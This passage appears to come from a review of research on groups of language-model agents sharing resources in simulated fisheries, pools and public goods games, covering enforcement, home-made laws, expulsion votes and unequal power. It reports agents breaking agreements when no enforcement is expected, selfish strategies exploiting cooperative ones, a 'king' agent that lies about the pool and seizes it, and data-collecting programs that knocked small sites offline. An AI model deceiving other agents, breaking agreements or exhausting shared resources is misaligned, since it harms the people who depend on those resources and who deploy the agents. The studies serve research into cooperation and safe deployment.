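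Other researchers doubt that good behaviour by each agent adds up to a cooperative group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small recent models to write a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Because the strategies are short programs, the researchers could run them in groups of up to 256. The agents couldn't talk to each other and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

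In the resource game, each player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. A full stock grows back completely if everyone is restrained, but is gone in one round if everyone takes double. Groups of 64 players that all used collective strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got only about halfway from the worst possible result to the best. The other two models' collective strategies did well at every group size. In a different game, where half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, collective agents wasted money by contributing when enough others already had.

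Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each pick a model and an attitude, compare earnings with a random other user, and tend to copy whoever earned more. With groups of four, the population settled 91 per cent of the way to the best result in the resource game. With groups of 64, it settled at 15 per cent, and about four in five users had chosen a selfish attitude.

The reason is much the same as for human morals. If half the agents are collective, about one in sixteen random groups of four will contain only collective agents, and those groups do so well that others copy them. A random group of 64 will practically never be all collective, so selfish agents almost always have someone to exploit.

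Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need institutions, such as reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do. They show that good aims may not survive competition where there are no contracts. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that good aims can fill the gaps in a contract. Neither paper tests whether a large group with both good aims and contracts would keep cooperating.

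### Punishment and home-made laws

Agents broke agreements less often when they expected enforcement. Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast a fixed agreement and changed only the prompt's wording about whether anyone would enforce it. In the simple two-player games, agents broke the agreement 4 per cent of the time when they expected enforcement and 27 per cent when they didn't. In the fishery, with a limit of 3 tons each, selfish agents broke it 51 per cent of the time when they expected enforcement and 85 per cent when they didn't. The gap is large, but this was a small test of one model.

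Evidence is mixed on whether smarter models use punishment better. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that models trained to reason at length tended to become free riders in SanctSim, a simulated public goods game with sanctions. Rehm found the reverse in a fishery where agents make their own laws.

In Rehm's version, agents fish, talk, and may each propose a law written as a short program. Software tests the proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters its effects, and a majority can then pass it. Laws can cap catches, levy fines, move fish between agents' accounts or expel a member. Each law stays in force until the game ends, so this version comes about as close as any of the simulations to the resource users Ostrom described who write their own rules.

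On the well-stocked lake, groups completed all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. This suggests that laws help, but the evidence is weak because Rehm made six such comparisons and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for that.

In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents at 7 each. Laws barely helped, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation. The agents often proposed the needed remedy, expelling members, but when the test showed who would go, such a law passed 1.6 per cent of the time. Many proposals were also clumsy. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 that named agents to expel would have removed two or more at once.

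Rehm then took one expulsion law from a run and put it to the vote again under different conditions. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion was delayed to a later round and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most of them knew it would expel somebody. Giving voters the full program to read lowered approval of both versions but left a wide gap between them.

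In the harshest version, two other changes helped groups more than the right to make laws did. Letting agents reason at length raised the number of groups that avoided starvation from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40, and all 11 did so by expelling a member. Starting groups with 100 units in a common treasury also raised the number to 11, and ten of those groups kept all five members by voting to share out the reserve. When one agent could pass laws on its own, 6 groups in 40 avoided starvation.

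### Bosses and kings

Borah's game tests what happens when one agent has more power than the others. Four agents share a pool that starts at 120 dollars. After each round, whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of 120. An agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to 30 dollars each. In another version, one agent is a "boss", who has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the other three took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king can also lie to the others about how much is in the pool.

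Across the six models Borah compares, the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds fell by an average of 53 per cent with a boss, 77 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king who could lie. GPT-5 lasted all twelve rounds in every run as an equal or under a boss, but in no run under a king.

Most of these kings pursued their own interests badly. If all four agents take 15 dollars a round, the pool refills and each earns 20 every round. A king who seizes the 75 that the others leave earns 25 once and then nothing. GPT-4o-mini's kings did roughly this, taking 96 per cent of what remained, and their pools were gone after one round. GPT-4o's kings did much better. In the runs Borah plots, they took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient selfish ruler would. A king with a long reign has some of a private owner's reasons to look after the resource, but only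 if it can plan that far ahead.

### From the game to deployed agents

The clearest lesson for real deployments is that one sentence can greatly change what agents do. Different instructions moved the same models from 0 to nearly 100 per cent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Rehm's harshest setting, 34 per cent of agents voted for their own removal when the ballot had no extra note, 91 per cent when it had a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent when it had one about self-interest. So the prompt matters at least as much as the model, and these games can't predict which prompts owners will write. An owner whose agent competes with others has an obvious reason to write a selfish one.

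How agents behave also depends on how the problem is described. Curvo and colleagues turned the lake into a shared house where agents have to clear away rubbish, though doing so leaves them individually worse off. The arithmetic was the same, but most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house liveable for all twelve months. A model's score in the fishery is therefore a poor guide to how it would share, say, an overloaded computer service.

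In most of these games every agent also runs on the same model, which probably makes agreement easier. Mixed groups were harder to predict. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others talked to it, and the fish lasted the year. When the other four were GPT-4-turbo agents, the fish lasted less than four months on average. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, they ran out in one month.

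The agents in these games also know that they are sharing a resource, because the prompt describes it and usually spells out the payoffs. A deployed agent may not know this. Willis and colleagues mention that programs collecting training data for language models competed so hard to download from small code-hosting sites that they knocked some of the sites offline. Nothing in that situation marked the sites as a commons, and the sites had no chance to communicate with the programs first.

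The samples are small, often five runs per setting, and none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The studies are more useful as tests that a developer can run before release. When an agent's strategy is written as code, as in the work of Willis and colleagues, the developer can also read the code, run it against thousands of copies of itself and reject it if the shared stock collapses.
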